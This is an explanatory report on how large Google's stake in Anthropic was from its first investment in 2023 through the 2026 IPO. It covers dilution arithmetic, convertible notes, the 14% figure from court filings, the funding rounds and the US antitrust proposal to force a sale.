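# Google's stake in Anthropic, from the first investment in 2023 to the $40 billion commitment of April 2026 and its effect on ownership

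## What does it mean to own a percentage of Anthropic?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Google, the search and cloud computing business of Alphabet, has invested in it since early 2023 and held 13.4% of its outstanding shares after Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported from the IPO prospectus that Anthropic must pay Google a minimum of roughly $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Google's cloud business resells Claude and keeps a fee, while Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the same corporate customers. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers,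 distribution partners, and competitors".

A stake is the percentage of a company's stock that an investor owns. Press reports have given different percentages for Google's stake in Anthropic, partly because Google's holding changed and partly because the percentages were calculated from different totals. A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which total was used.

### Shares, notes and votes

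The simplest total is outstanding shares, which the glossary of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2024), defines as the shares that a company has issued and that somebody still holds. Common stock usually carries a vote, and its holders get paid last if the company is sold. Investors in a private company's funding rounds typically buy preferred stock instead. Its holders get paid before common stockholders in a sale, and they may have the right to buy enough shares in each later round to keep their percentage.

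A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Until it converts, the lender owns no shares. Amazon, Anthropic's other large cloud investor, lent it billions this way in 2023 and 2024. Those notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the IPO price of $83, each dollar Amazon lent at the lower conversion price could become almost $40 of stock.

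Notes like these also distort the issuing company's accounts. When the share price rises, the shares that the company may have to hand over become more valuable, and it must record the increase as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traced a "loss" of roughly $80 billion to this revaluation. Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026.

A percentage of Anthropic's stock is a percentage of its economic value, but it doesn't show how much voting power the holder has. Google and Amazon hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy but generally no vote. The two classes differ only in voting and conversion, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the filing a US company uses to register a public share offering. The holders of Class N are mainly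 business partners, and their shares generally become Class A when they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.

### Valuations and the fully diluted total

The pre-money valuation is what a company is worth, at the price of a funding round, before it receives the new money. The post-money valuation adds that money. An investor's stake depends on which valuation is used. In the SEC's example, an investor who puts $250,000 into a company valued at $1 million gets 20% if the valuation is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money. Anthropic (2026) gave a post-money valuation of $965 billion for its May 2026 round, which raised $65 billion. The pre-money valuation was therefore $900 billion, and investors in that round bought about 6.7% of the company.

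Valuations of private companies are normally based on fully diluted shares, which are the outstanding shares plus those that convertible notes, options and staff awards could still turn into. Definitions vary slightly. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) includes the whole pool that a company has set aside for staff options, even those it has not yet granted.

In an example from the law firm Perkins Coie, the founders hold 4 million shares, new investors buy 4 million at $0.50 each, and 2 million are reserved for options. The post-money valuation is the share price times all 10 million shares, or $5 million. The new investors own 40% of those 10 million shares. But nobody holds the option shares yet, so the investors own 50% of the 8 million shares outstanding.

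### An invented example

Suppose a company has 100 shares and no notes or options. One investor holds 14 of them, bought at $1 each, and so has a stake of 14%. The company then sells 10 new shares to other people at $10 each. Its pre-money valuation is $1,000 and its post-money valuation is $1,100. The investor still has 14 shares, but now out of 110:

14 ÷ 110 = 12.7%

This fall in percentage is called dilution. The investor has lost no shares and no money, since 14 shares at $10 each are worth $140 both just before and just after the sale.

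To stay at 14%, the investor has to buy some of the new shares. If the company sells 10 in all, the investor needs 14% of them, which is 1.4 shares, because 15.4 ÷ 110 = 14%. If the other buyers take their full 10 and the company issues the investor's shares on top, the total grows again and the investor needs slightly more. The number *x* has to satisfy

(14 + *x*) ÷ (110 + *x*) = 0.14

which gives about 1.63 shares. Even the smaller purchase is expensive. At $10 a share, 1.4 shares cost $14, as much as the investor paid for the first 14 shares together. It has doubled the money it has put in and its percentage has not moved.

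Now suppose that the investor did not invest in the round but had earlier lent the company money on a note that can convert into 6 shares, and that the staff hold options on another 14 shares. There are then three defensible answers to how much the investor owns.

| Basis | Investor's shares | All shares | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding shares | 14 | 110 | 12.7% |
| Outstanding shares, if the investor converts its note | 20 | 116 | 17.2% |
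| Fully diluted shares | 20 | 130 | 15.4% |

The first answer leaves out the note, which would raise the investor's holding from 14 shares to 20 if it converted. Conversion would also add those 6 shares to the company's total, so the investor's percentage stake would grow proportionally less than its number of shares.

### One holding, two percentages

Amazon's stake illustrates the first two rows. After the IPO it held about 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of Anthropic. It had converted only part of its notes, and converting the rest would bring it to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6%, according to the prospectus figures that Lichtenberg reported. Both percentages are correct, but even the higher one is not fully diluted. It implies a total of a little under 15 billion shares, which is roughly the number outstanding plus only the shares from Amazon's remaining notes.

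A note can also keep an investor's stake under a contractual limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Google has agreed to buy about $10 billion of stock alongside the IPO, but if the full purchase would take it over an ownership threshold, it can receive fewer shares and invest the rest through a "rollover note".

A percentage depends on its date as well as its definition. The 13.7% in that headline is Anthropic's projection for Google on November 17, 2026, at an assumed price of $74 a share. The final prospectus, which uses the actual price and a larger offering, gives 13.4%. Zinner (2026) specifies in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this is a share of the stock outstanding after the offering and the private sale, but before the extra shares that the underwriters (the banks that ran the offering) had an option to buy. They bought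 all 147 million, which slightly reduced every existing holder's percentage.

The listing as a whole diluted Anthropic's owners by about as much as in the invented example. By Anthropic's count, it issued about 1.10 billion new Class A shares in the offering and 313 million Class N shares in the private sale to Google and six other companies. Together, these are roughly a tenth of all the shares outstanding afterwards. Existing stockholders also sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, which diluted nobody because those shares already existed.

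### Money in, percentage held, market value

The amount an investor has paid, the percentage it owns and the value of its holding are different measures, and one is often a poor guide to the others. By November 2026 Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $33 billion, on Lichtenberg's figures, but Amazon held the larger stake. What an investor gets for its money depends on the share price when it buys, or on the conversion price it agreed years before.

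The percentage an investor owns and the value of its stake regularly move in opposite directions. When a company sells new shares at a higher price than last time, holders who don't buy end up with a smaller percentage, but the market value of their shares rises. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $12.3 billion of gains from an upward revaluation of its Anthropic holdings after a funding round and the conversion of some of its notes into preferred stock (Fortune, 2026). Once a stock trades publicly, the value of a stake can change without the company issuing shares or raising money. Anthropic closed at $88.91 on November 20, above its offer price of $83, which on paper added more than $11 billion to the value of the shares Amazon already held.

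### What outsiders could know, and how far to trust it

Until the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was a private company, and US law requires private companies to disclose little about who owns them. They can sell shares in offerings that are exempt from SEC registration. A company that uses the most common set of exemptions files a Form D, a brief notice with its executives' names, the size of the offering and the date of the first sale. The capitalization table, which lists the shareholders and their holdings, stays private. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, but the contents were not public until October 26.

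Even a government inquiry did little to fill the gap in public information. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, ordered Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) says that public information and press releases had "left gaps" in the staff's understanding. The staff then had to aggregate or anonymize what the companies had given them in confidence, and they relied on newspaper reports for the size of Google's investment.

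That left mixed evidence about what percentage Google owned. The list below ranks the sources for this question from most to least reliable.

1. The final prospectus comes first, followed by the earlier versions of the S-1 and the contracts attached to them. Anthropic is the party that knows all its holders, and the law prohibits misrepresentation in a share offering. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers, however, as the cover page makes clear. Early versions are also incomplete: Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing, still had blanks for the price and the number of shares. And Anthropic blacked out parts of the contracts, including several conversion prices and the revenue targets behind Google's funding, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found.

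2. Court papers are next. The 14% figure for Google in March 2025 comes from these. Lawyers and companies risk penalties if they mislead a court, and the papers can contain an actual percentage and actual contract terms. They cover whatever the case needed, though, at one date, and a number taken from them may arrive without the total it refers to.

3. The published accounts of investors are at least as dependable as court papers on money and gains, since auditors examine the annual ones. On percentages they are weaker, because the reader has to work backwards from dollars. Amazon did not disclose its percentage, and in June 2026 outside estimates from its filings ranged over the "mid-to-high teens", or about $135 billion to $160 billion of stock. That was close to the 14.6% it later held in shares and far below the 23.6% with its notes.

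4. Company announcements are usually accurate in what they contain, but the company chooses what that is. Anthropic's notices of funding rounds gave the amount and the valuation, which is enough to work out how much a round diluted existing holders who did not take part, but not who those holders were.

5. Newspaper reports of private deals come last, especially where the reporter relies on people who remain unnamed. They were often the only source, and several proved broadly right. Their usual weakness is the difference between a promise and a payment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that Google had agreed to invest "up to" $2 billion, on top of an earlier $550 million. In the FTC staff's table, fifteen months later, the two had become an investment of $2.55 billion, with the ceiling added in as if Google had already paid all of it.

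## How did Google come to invest over $3 billion between 2023 and 2025?

Google first invested about $300 million in Anthropic in early 2023, and its total investment had passed $3 billion by March 2025. By then it had also promised $750 million more for September 2025. The total comes from court papers, and most of the individual amounts come from newspaper reports. The amounts are consistent with the total if Google had paid most of its October 2023 commitment by March 2025.

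### The first purchases

Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, announced a partnership with Anthropic on February 3, 2023. Anthropic was about two years old, and its Claude chatbot was still in a limited test. According to Mollman (2023), *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, the *Financial Times* reported that Google invested $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%, and the *New York Times* reported a valuation of roughly $5 billion.

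These numbers do not fit a single sale. Paying $300 million for 10% values the company at $3 billion, but $300 million buys only 6% at a valuation of $5 billion. The $5 billion figure may come from Anthropic's next funding round, the Series C of May 2023, which raised $450 million. Kando's *Financial Transaction*, a database entry on that round, gives a pre-money valuation of $4.55 billion, which makes the post-money valuation $5 billion. Both newspapers could have been right if Google had bought earlier at a lower price.

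Kando also lists Google among the buyers in the Series C, without an amount. Google probably did buy something between its first $300 million investment and the $2 billion of October 2023, because the *Wall Street Journal* put its investment before that October at $550 million, $250 million more than the February reports. Summaries tend to leave this purchase out. Tech Newsday's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic* (2026), for example, goes straight from the $300 million to the $2 billion.

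It is less likely that the whole $250 million went into the Series C. That would have been more than half of the round, but Spark Capital led it and gained board representation, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. The February investment may have been larger than $300 million.

### Larger promises

In October 2023 Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. An Anthropic spokesperson said Google had paid $500 million up front and would add the other $1.5 billion over time. Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic the month before.

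Anthropic and Google also agreed in 2023 that Google could own at most 15% of Anthropic, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. The public did not learn of this cap until 2025.

In January 2025, the *Financial Times* reported Google's next investment in Anthropic, of more than $1 billion. Anthropic was then negotiating a funding round at a valuation of $60 billion, up from $18 billion the year before, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted by securitiex in *Complex forecast topic*. The round closed in March at a valuation of $61.5 billion.

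That same month, the *New York Times* obtained court filings that showed Google's total investment for the first time, along with its 14% stake. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of the filings, Google had invested more than $3 billion over several rounds and was due to invest another $750 million in September 2025 through convertible debt.

The table lists Google's reported investments. The valuations come from Anthropic's funding rounds at about the same time, and Google may have invested at a different price.

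| Date | Amount | Instrument | Valuation | Promised or paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | About $300 million | Reported as a stake of about 10% | $3 billion implied, $5 billion reported | Apparently paid by October 2023 | *Financial Times*, cited by Mollman |
| May 2023 | Unknown, at most about $250 million if the other reports are right | Preferred stock (Series C) | $5 billion | Paid, if Google took part | Kando |
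| October 2023 | Up to $2 billion | Not specified, probably notes at least in part | None reported | $500 million paid at once, $1.5 billion promised | *Wall Street Journal* and an Anthropic spokesperson |
| January 2025 | More than $1 billion | Not specified | $60 billion, under negotiation | At least partly paid by March 2025, if the court total counts only payments | *Financial Times* |
| September 2025 | $750 million | Convertible note | $61.5 billion when disclosed, $183 billion when due | Promised, payment unconfirmed | Court filings, reported by Data Center Dynamics |

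### Do the amounts add up to "over $3 billion"?

They do if Google paid everything it had promised before March 2025. Starting from the *Financial Times* figure for the first investment, the sum is

$0.3 billion + $2 billion + $1 billion = $3.3 billion

The total is $3.55 billion if we start instead from the *Wall Street Journal*'s $550 million, which should already include any Series C purchase. Both totals leave out the September note, as the court total did.

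The total also gives some idea of how much of the promised money had arrived. The $550 million, the first $500 million of the October 2023 commitment and the whole $1 billion reported in January 2025 add up to $2.05 billion. Even if Google had paid all of that, it would have needed to pay at least $950 million of the $1.5 billion it had promised to add over time to get past $3 billion. Some of the January money must also have arrived, because everything before it adds up to $2.55 billion at most. This reasoning fails if the lawyers counted promises as investments, as newspapers and the FTC's staff sometimes did.

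The January and September amounts could also overlap. If the $750 million note was part of the "more than $1 billion" reported in January, Google would have paid only about $250 million of that by March, for a total of around $2.8 billion. That is less than the court figure unless the January commitment was at least $1.2 billion. The note was more likely separate, which would bring Google's commitments by the end of 2025 to a little over $4 billion.

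The amounts grew mostly because Anthropic's shares became more expensive. One percent of the company cost $50 million at the Series C valuation and $615 million at the March 2025 valuation. The planned $750 million was two and a half times Google's first reported investment, but at the March price it would have bought only 1.2% of Anthropic.

### Did Google pay the September 2025 note?

Thurrott's explanation of the note was that it would bring Google up to its 15% maximum. The arithmetic supports this. At a valuation of $61.5 billion, a 14% stake was worth $8.61 billion. If Google added $750 million in new shares at the same price, its stake would be

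(8.61 + 0.75) ÷ (61.5 + 0.75) = 15.0%

Before the note was due, Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a post-money valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). At that valuation, $750 million would buy about 0.4% of the company. The number of shares Google would receive for the note therefore depended on whether the conversion price was fixed in advance or based on the latest round.

It is unconfirmed whether Google paid for the September 2025 note, but the IPO filings offer some indirect evidence. According to Technopolis News, Google's stake came partly from converted notes, so Google lent Anthropic money at some point and later exchanged the loans for shares. The September 2025 note may not have been one of those loans. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes $6.2 billion of older loans from Amazon that were still outstanding, and mentions no such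 debt to Google. If Google did pay in September 2025, the note had probably converted by the time Anthropic filed its S-1.

Google's total spending can't show whether it paid $750 million more or less, because a much larger amount is missing from the reports. By Lichtenberg's figures, Google had invested about $23 billion before the IPO, including $10 billion for preferred stock under the 2026 agreement. The reports from 2023 to 2025 account for far less than the remaining $13 billion, even with the note included. The difference is another purchase of about $9 billion, probably made in 2026, since buying that much stock in late 2025 would have taken Google well over its cap.

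### Why use convertible notes?

The ownership cap explains much of how Google came to invest over $3 billion, because an investor that has reached its cap can still lend. According to Zinner's description of the terms in the S-1, any amount above the cap stays in interest-free notes. Amazon's $6.2 billion of old loans remained as notes because converting them into shares would have pushed Amazon above its own cap of 12%.

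Dilution can then make room for further conversion by reducing an investor's stake. In the September 2025 round, new money made up 7.1% of the post-money valuation, so an investor that held 14% before the round and bought nothing would have held about 13% afterward.

Convertible notes also suited both sides. A lender with a fixed conversion price, such as Amazon, benefited as Anthropic's valuation rose from $5 billion to $183 billion in a little over two years. Anthropic received cash for computing long before it had to issue the shares. Its other owners' stakes were diluted later, when the notes converted at prices far below the market's.

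A lender is also better protected than a shareholder if the company fails, because creditors have a claim on its assets before stockholders do. Amazon had further protection because, if its notes matured without converting, it could take repayment in cash or deduct the debt from what it owed Anthropic under their commercial agreements. It is unclear whether Google's early notes had the same clause, so Amazon's terms are only a guide to what Google may have agreed.

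Conversion can take years. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. According to Fortune, an April 2026 filing still listed $42.2 billion of Amazon's $74.2 billion position as notes. The rest was non-voting preferred stock.

### What the S-1 changes in the press reports

The newspapers described each investment as a separate deal, but Zinner's account of the S-1 traces the financing from Google and Amazon to agreements made in 2023 and 2024. The "new" investment of January 2025 may therefore have been a payment under an agreement signed the year before. However, Zinner gives the dates for the two investors together, which does not establish that Google signed an agreement in 2024.

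According to the S-1, Google's ownership is capped at 14.99%, but Google can waive the limit. The waiver may have been added in the 2026 agreement, so the cap may still have been absolute when Data Center Dynamics wrote in 2025 that Google was "only allowed to own up to 15 percent".

Some reports of the IPO filings are also incomplete. Technopolis News attributed Google's stake to converted notes and the shares Google bought alongside the IPO, which leaves out the $10 billion of preferred stock from 2026 and, if Kando is right, the Series C shares from 2023. Notes were an important part of Google's early investment, but the reports clearly identify only the September 2025 commitment as a note. The share of the first $3 billion invested through notes is unknown.

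### The cloud agreements and the stated reasons

Under the February 2023 partnership, Google Cloud became Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider", according to the announcement reproduced by securitiex. Google planned to build large clusters of chips for Anthropic to train and run its models on. The clusters would use graphics processing units (GPUs), the standard chips for AI, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs. Google was thus becoming both a shareholder in Anthropic and a supplier to it, and Anthropic could spend some of Google's money on Google's services.

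Google Cloud said that under the partnership it would give Anthropic the computing power to build reliable and trustworthy AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said, "This partnership gives us the cloud infrastructure performance and scale we need." He added that Anthropic was about to offer its systems to more people.

Competition with Microsoft is an obvious further motive for Google, though neither statement mentioned it. A month earlier, news had emerged that Microsoft would invest $10 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after putting in $3 billion since 2019. Microsoft planned to build OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, which directly threatened Google's main business. Mollman's article, written the day after the announcement, made this comparison, but this motive remains an inference. Google did not comment when the court papers revealed the size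 of its stake two years later, according to Thurrott.

Google was Anthropic's "preferred" cloud provider, but not its exclusive one. Amazon later became Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner" and began building it a cluster with hundreds of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Data Center Dynamics reported that by March 2025 Anthropic was using Google Cloud for some of its training and some of the work of running finished models, but talked more in public about Amazon.

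Google's resale of Claude was a small business at first. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Google, Amazon and Microsoft together brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to prospectus figures that Lichtenberg reported.

In October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million of Google's TPU chips, the largest expansion of Anthropic's TPU use up to that point. Well over a gigawatt of capacity was due to come online in 2026. Google Cloud said Anthropic chose TPUs for their price-performance and efficiency, and because it already had experience with them.

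## What did the 14% figure of March 2025 show?

On March 11, 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. The figure came from Anthropic's court papers, and the public had no newer one from the company until the IPO filings of autumn 2026. Journalists therefore kept using it for more than a year, while Anthropic sold tens of billions of dollars of stock to other investors. If Google had bought nothing after March 2025, its stake would have fallen to between 10% and 12% by February 2026.

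### Where the number came from

The reporters, Cade Metz, Nico Grant and David McCabe, used papers that Anthropic had filed in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. The Justice Department had proposed making Google sell its interests in AI companies, and on February 14, 2025, Anthropic asked the judge for permission to argue against this in court. According to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*, Anthropic wanted to submit a friend-of-the-court brief and written testimony from Tom Brown, one of its co-founders (the article wrongly calls him its chief executive).

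The exact size of Google's holding was redacted in the public versions of these papers. MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025) reports that Anthropic's February motion called Google a minority investor. According to Siegler, in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*, the *Times* saw the numbers because Anthropic's lawyers sent the newspaper an unredacted version.

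This makes the 14% more reliable than the earlier press estimates. It is less clear which paper contained the number and on what date it was correct. The February papers are the most likely source, but in the passage that Gruber (2026) and Siegler both quote, the *Times* described its source only as legal filings.

### What Anthropic told the court

According to that passage, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own at most 15%. It had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to appoint a board observer, who can attend directors' meetings without voting. The two companies had agreed in 2023 to the $750 million note that was due in September 2025.

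In the February motion, Anthropic also said that Google had no exclusive rights to its products or innovations, according to MLex. Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting Google as a passive investor, because the government was concerned about Google's power over possible competitors. But it also had a reason to present the stake as large. In the same papers, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*, Anthropic argued that a forced sale "could depress Anthropic's market value" and make it harder to raise money. That argument would be weak if Google owned only 2% or 3%. Because Anthropic had incentives in both directions, there is little reason to suspect that it distorted the percentage.

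The list of missing rights covers only Google's power as a shareholder. Anthropic acknowledged in the February papers that it had "committed extensively" to chips made by Google and Amazon, and that both companies supplied it with cloud computing.

### What 14% was worth

Anthropic (2025) announced its $3.5 billion Series E round on March 3, eight days before the article. At the round's post-money valuation of $61.5 billion, Google's 14% was worth $8.61 billion.

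Siegler made the same calculation using a total investment of just over $3 billion, and put the paper return at around three times the money invested. Press reports add up to a larger investment, between $3.3 billion and $3.55 billion. If that range is right, the stake was worth about 2.5 times what Google paid, and the paper gain was a little over $5 billion.

The $8.61 billion is probably too high, for two reasons. First, if the 14% comes from the February papers, it describes Anthropic before the Series E. At the pre-money valuation of $58 billion, the stake would have been worth $8.12 billion, and the round would have diluted it to 13.2% by the time the *Times* published. Anthropic's announcement of the round does not name Google as a buyer, although it mentions unnamed "existing investors".

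The other reason is that the 14% may have been a percentage of outstanding shares rather than of the fully diluted total, which also includes options and unconverted notes. If those made up a fifth of that total, 14% of the outstanding shares would have been only 11.2% of the fully diluted total, worth $6.9 billion.

### Did the 14% include unconverted notes?

It is unknown exactly what the 14% included. The *Times* wrote that Google "owns" 14% and described the $750 million note as an additional investment, so the 14% almost certainly left out that note. Google may also have held earlier notes, but the quoted passage does not mention any.

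Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, described the 14% as "straight equity", unlike Amazon's mix of stock and notes. But the passage from the *Times* has no such wording, and Technopolis News later reported from the IPO filings that part of Google's holding came from converted notes. Those notes could have converted before or after March 2025.

Share prices allow a rough check of the 14% figure. *Anthropic stock*, a page on the private-share marketplace Forge, lists the price per share in each funding round. The March 2025 price was $56.09, which implies about 1.10 billion fully diluted shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Google would have needed about 154 million of them to own 14%.

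Its reported purchases fall short of that:

| Purchase | How the shares are estimated | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | The reported 10% of the company, using the share count before the Series C that Forge's figures imply | About 37 million |
| By October 2023 | The other $250 million, at the Series C price of $11.23 | About 22 million |
| October 2023 | Forge's entry for a $1.05 billion sale to Alphabet and its venture arm at $30 | 35 million |
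| January 2025 | $1 billion at the Series E price | About 18 million |
| Total | | About 112 million, or 10.2% |

The October 2023 entry suggests that about half of Google's $2 billion commitment that month was for preferred stock. The remaining $950 million may have been notes. The entry is also about twice the $500 million that Google reportedly paid upfront, so Forge may be listing shares that Google paid for later.

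Amazon's cheaper notes convert at about $2.09 a share. Forge lists several batches of shares sold at $20.93, which would be the same price if Anthropic later split each share into ten. At $20.93, Google's remaining $950 million would have bought 45 million shares and brought its total to about 157 million, or 14.3%. This near match suggests that the 14% included shares from notes, whether or not those notes had converted yet. It could be a coincidence, because no source gives the conversion price of Google's notes and the first row of the table rests on a newspaper's estimate. Anthropic may instead have calculated the percentage from a smaller total, such as outstanding shares.

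### The rounds that followed

Anthropic raised money from other investors twice more in the next eleven months, and its valuation rose about sixfold. It named about twenty significant investors in its Series F of September 2025 and more than thirty in its Series G of February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google is on neither list, but the lists are incomplete.

Between those rounds, Anthropic (2025) announced that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. A source close to the deal told RTTNews that it valued Anthropic at around $350 billion. The Series G included part of this money, so adding the full $15 billion to that round would count some of it twice.

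| Date | Round | Amount | Post-money valuation | New money as a share of the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| November 18, 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $15 billion, partly included in the Series G | About $350 billion, as reported | Not calculated, to avoid double counting |
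| February 12, 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |

The Series G was one of the largest private funding rounds in the technology industry's history, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Even so, it diluted existing owners by less than 8%, because the share price had risen so much.

### What would 14% have become?

The simplest estimate multiplies Google's stake by the pre-money valuation of each round and divides by the post-money valuation. If Google held 14% after the Series E and bought nothing in the next two rounds, its stake in February 2026 was

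14% × (170 ÷ 183) × (350 ÷ 380) = 12.0%

This counts only the dilution from new money, as if every dollar had bought shares at the price of the round. Companies also issue shares to staff and to lenders who convert their notes. Forge's prices capture this additional dilution, because dividing each valuation by the share price gives the total number of shares:

| Date | Price per share | Implied fully diluted shares | Google's stake with 154 million shares |
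|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $56.09 | 1.10 billion | 14.0% |
| September 2025 | $140.97 | 1.30 billion | 11.8% |
| February 2026 | $259.14 | 1.47 billion | 10.5% |

The number of shares grew by about 370 million. At the prices of the two rounds, the $43 billion raised would have bought only 208 million. Old notes probably account for some of the rest. By Forge's breakdown, $420 million of the Series F and $278 million of the Series G bought 33 million shares at $20.93 each. At the prices other investors paid, the same money would have bought 4 million. Larger reserves of shares for staff could explain much of the remainder, but Forge's page does not show how many Anthropic set aside.

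Both estimates are lower if the 14% dates from before the Series E:

| Date of the 14% | Dilution from new money only | Dilution from all new shares |
|---|---|---|
| After the Series E | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Before the Series E | 11.3% | 9.9% |

If Anthropic calculated the 14% from fully diluted shares, the right-hand column is the better guide because it includes every source of dilution. If Anthropic used outstanding shares, the result depends on how many notes and options turned into shares during the year, which can't be determined from these prices.

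All four estimates assume that Google did not buy or sell shares or convert notes after March 2025. They also leave out whatever Microsoft and Nvidia invested outside the Series G, but even if their whole $15 billion had come on top of the round, at the same share price, the 12.0% estimate would have fallen only to 11.5%.

The September 2025 note could have had a larger effect, if Google paid it. At the Series F price it would have added about 0.4 percentage points to Google's stake, but the companies may have fixed the conversion price when they agreed to the note in 2023. At $20.93 a share, the note would have converted into 36 million shares, enough to raise a stake of 10.5% to nearly 13%. Google's stake in February 2026 may therefore have been higher than these estimates.

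Anthropic's ownership changed little between February and Google's new commitment on April 24, 2026. Amazon invested another $5 billion after the end of March, according to Nolan. At the February share price, this investment would have lowered Google's stake by less than 0.2 percentage points, whether it came just before or just after Google's commitment.

### Reports that still used 14%

In May 2026, Gruber quoted the *Times* article and applied its 14% figure to Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, which put Google's stake at "a little north of $50 billion". He presented this as a rough guess, and it left out the stock that Google had agreed to buy ten days earlier. At the same valuation, a stake of 10% to 12% would have been worth about $38 billion to $46 billion.

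Nolan wrote in June that court documents "have confirmed" a stake of roughly 14%, and valued it at about $135 billion. The Series H round, which Anthropic (2026) announced on May 28, would by itself have diluted a 12.0% stake to 11.2%. But Google had also committed $10 billion in April, so its real stake in June may have been closer to 14% than these estimates. If so, Nolan's percentage was about right, but not because of the court documents, which were more than a year old.

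The April purchase is also evidence that Google no longer held 14%. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google would pay the $10 billion immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, the same as the valuation before new money in February. If Google had still owned 14%, the purchase would have raised its stake to just over 16%, above the 15% limit that Anthropic had described to the court. A 12% stake would have risen to between 14% and 15%. The companies could have waived the limit or put part of the money into notes, but they would not have needed to do either if dilution had already reduced Google's stake.

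## Could competition authorities make Google sell?

The US Justice Department asked a court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request less than four months later. In September 2025 the judge rejected a milder measure that would have required Google to tell the government about new AI investments in advance. The British competition authority decided in November 2024 that it had no power to review the partnership. None of these proceedings requires Google to sell, but authorities in either country could still open a case about its later purchases.

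### The search case

The Justice Department made its request in a lawsuit over Google's search engine. The department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories filed a similar suit about two months later. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to be the default search engine on their products, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The ruling was not based on Google's investments in other companies.

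By the time the case moved on to remedies, people had begun asking chatbots questions they used to type into search engines. No witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 did. The government therefore wanted to open up the search market and stop Google from extending its dominance to AI.

### The proposal to force a sale

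On November 20, 2024, the Justice Department and the states proposed barring Google from owning any interest in a search competitor or a "rival query-based AI product". Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2024), Google would have had to disclose such holdings, stop using them to discourage competing products, and sell them within six months. Google would also have needed the government's approval for new investments in actual or potential search competitors. The Edge Singapore reported, citing people familiar with the department's thinking, that the provision was meant to cover Anthropic.

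The department thought new competition in search was most likely to come from AI products that answer questions. It argued that Google's investments in potential rivals would "stifle emerging competition or reduce their incentives to challenge Google". This was a prediction, because the 2024 ruling was about distribution contracts and had not examined what Google did with its shareholdings. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, objected that the illegal conduct was exclusive dealing, which owning part of another company does not involve.

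### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic told the court in February 2025 that the proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex. It wrote in court papers quoted by MediaPost that Google's investments "were never part of this case". The government replied that Anthropic had known since October 2024 that the remedies might separate it from Google.

Anthropic mainly argued that a "forced, expedited sale" would make it harder for the company to raise money and therefore to develop new products. It said this would give an "unjustified windfall" to larger competitors, including Google's own Gemini, and so weaken the competition that the government wanted to protect.

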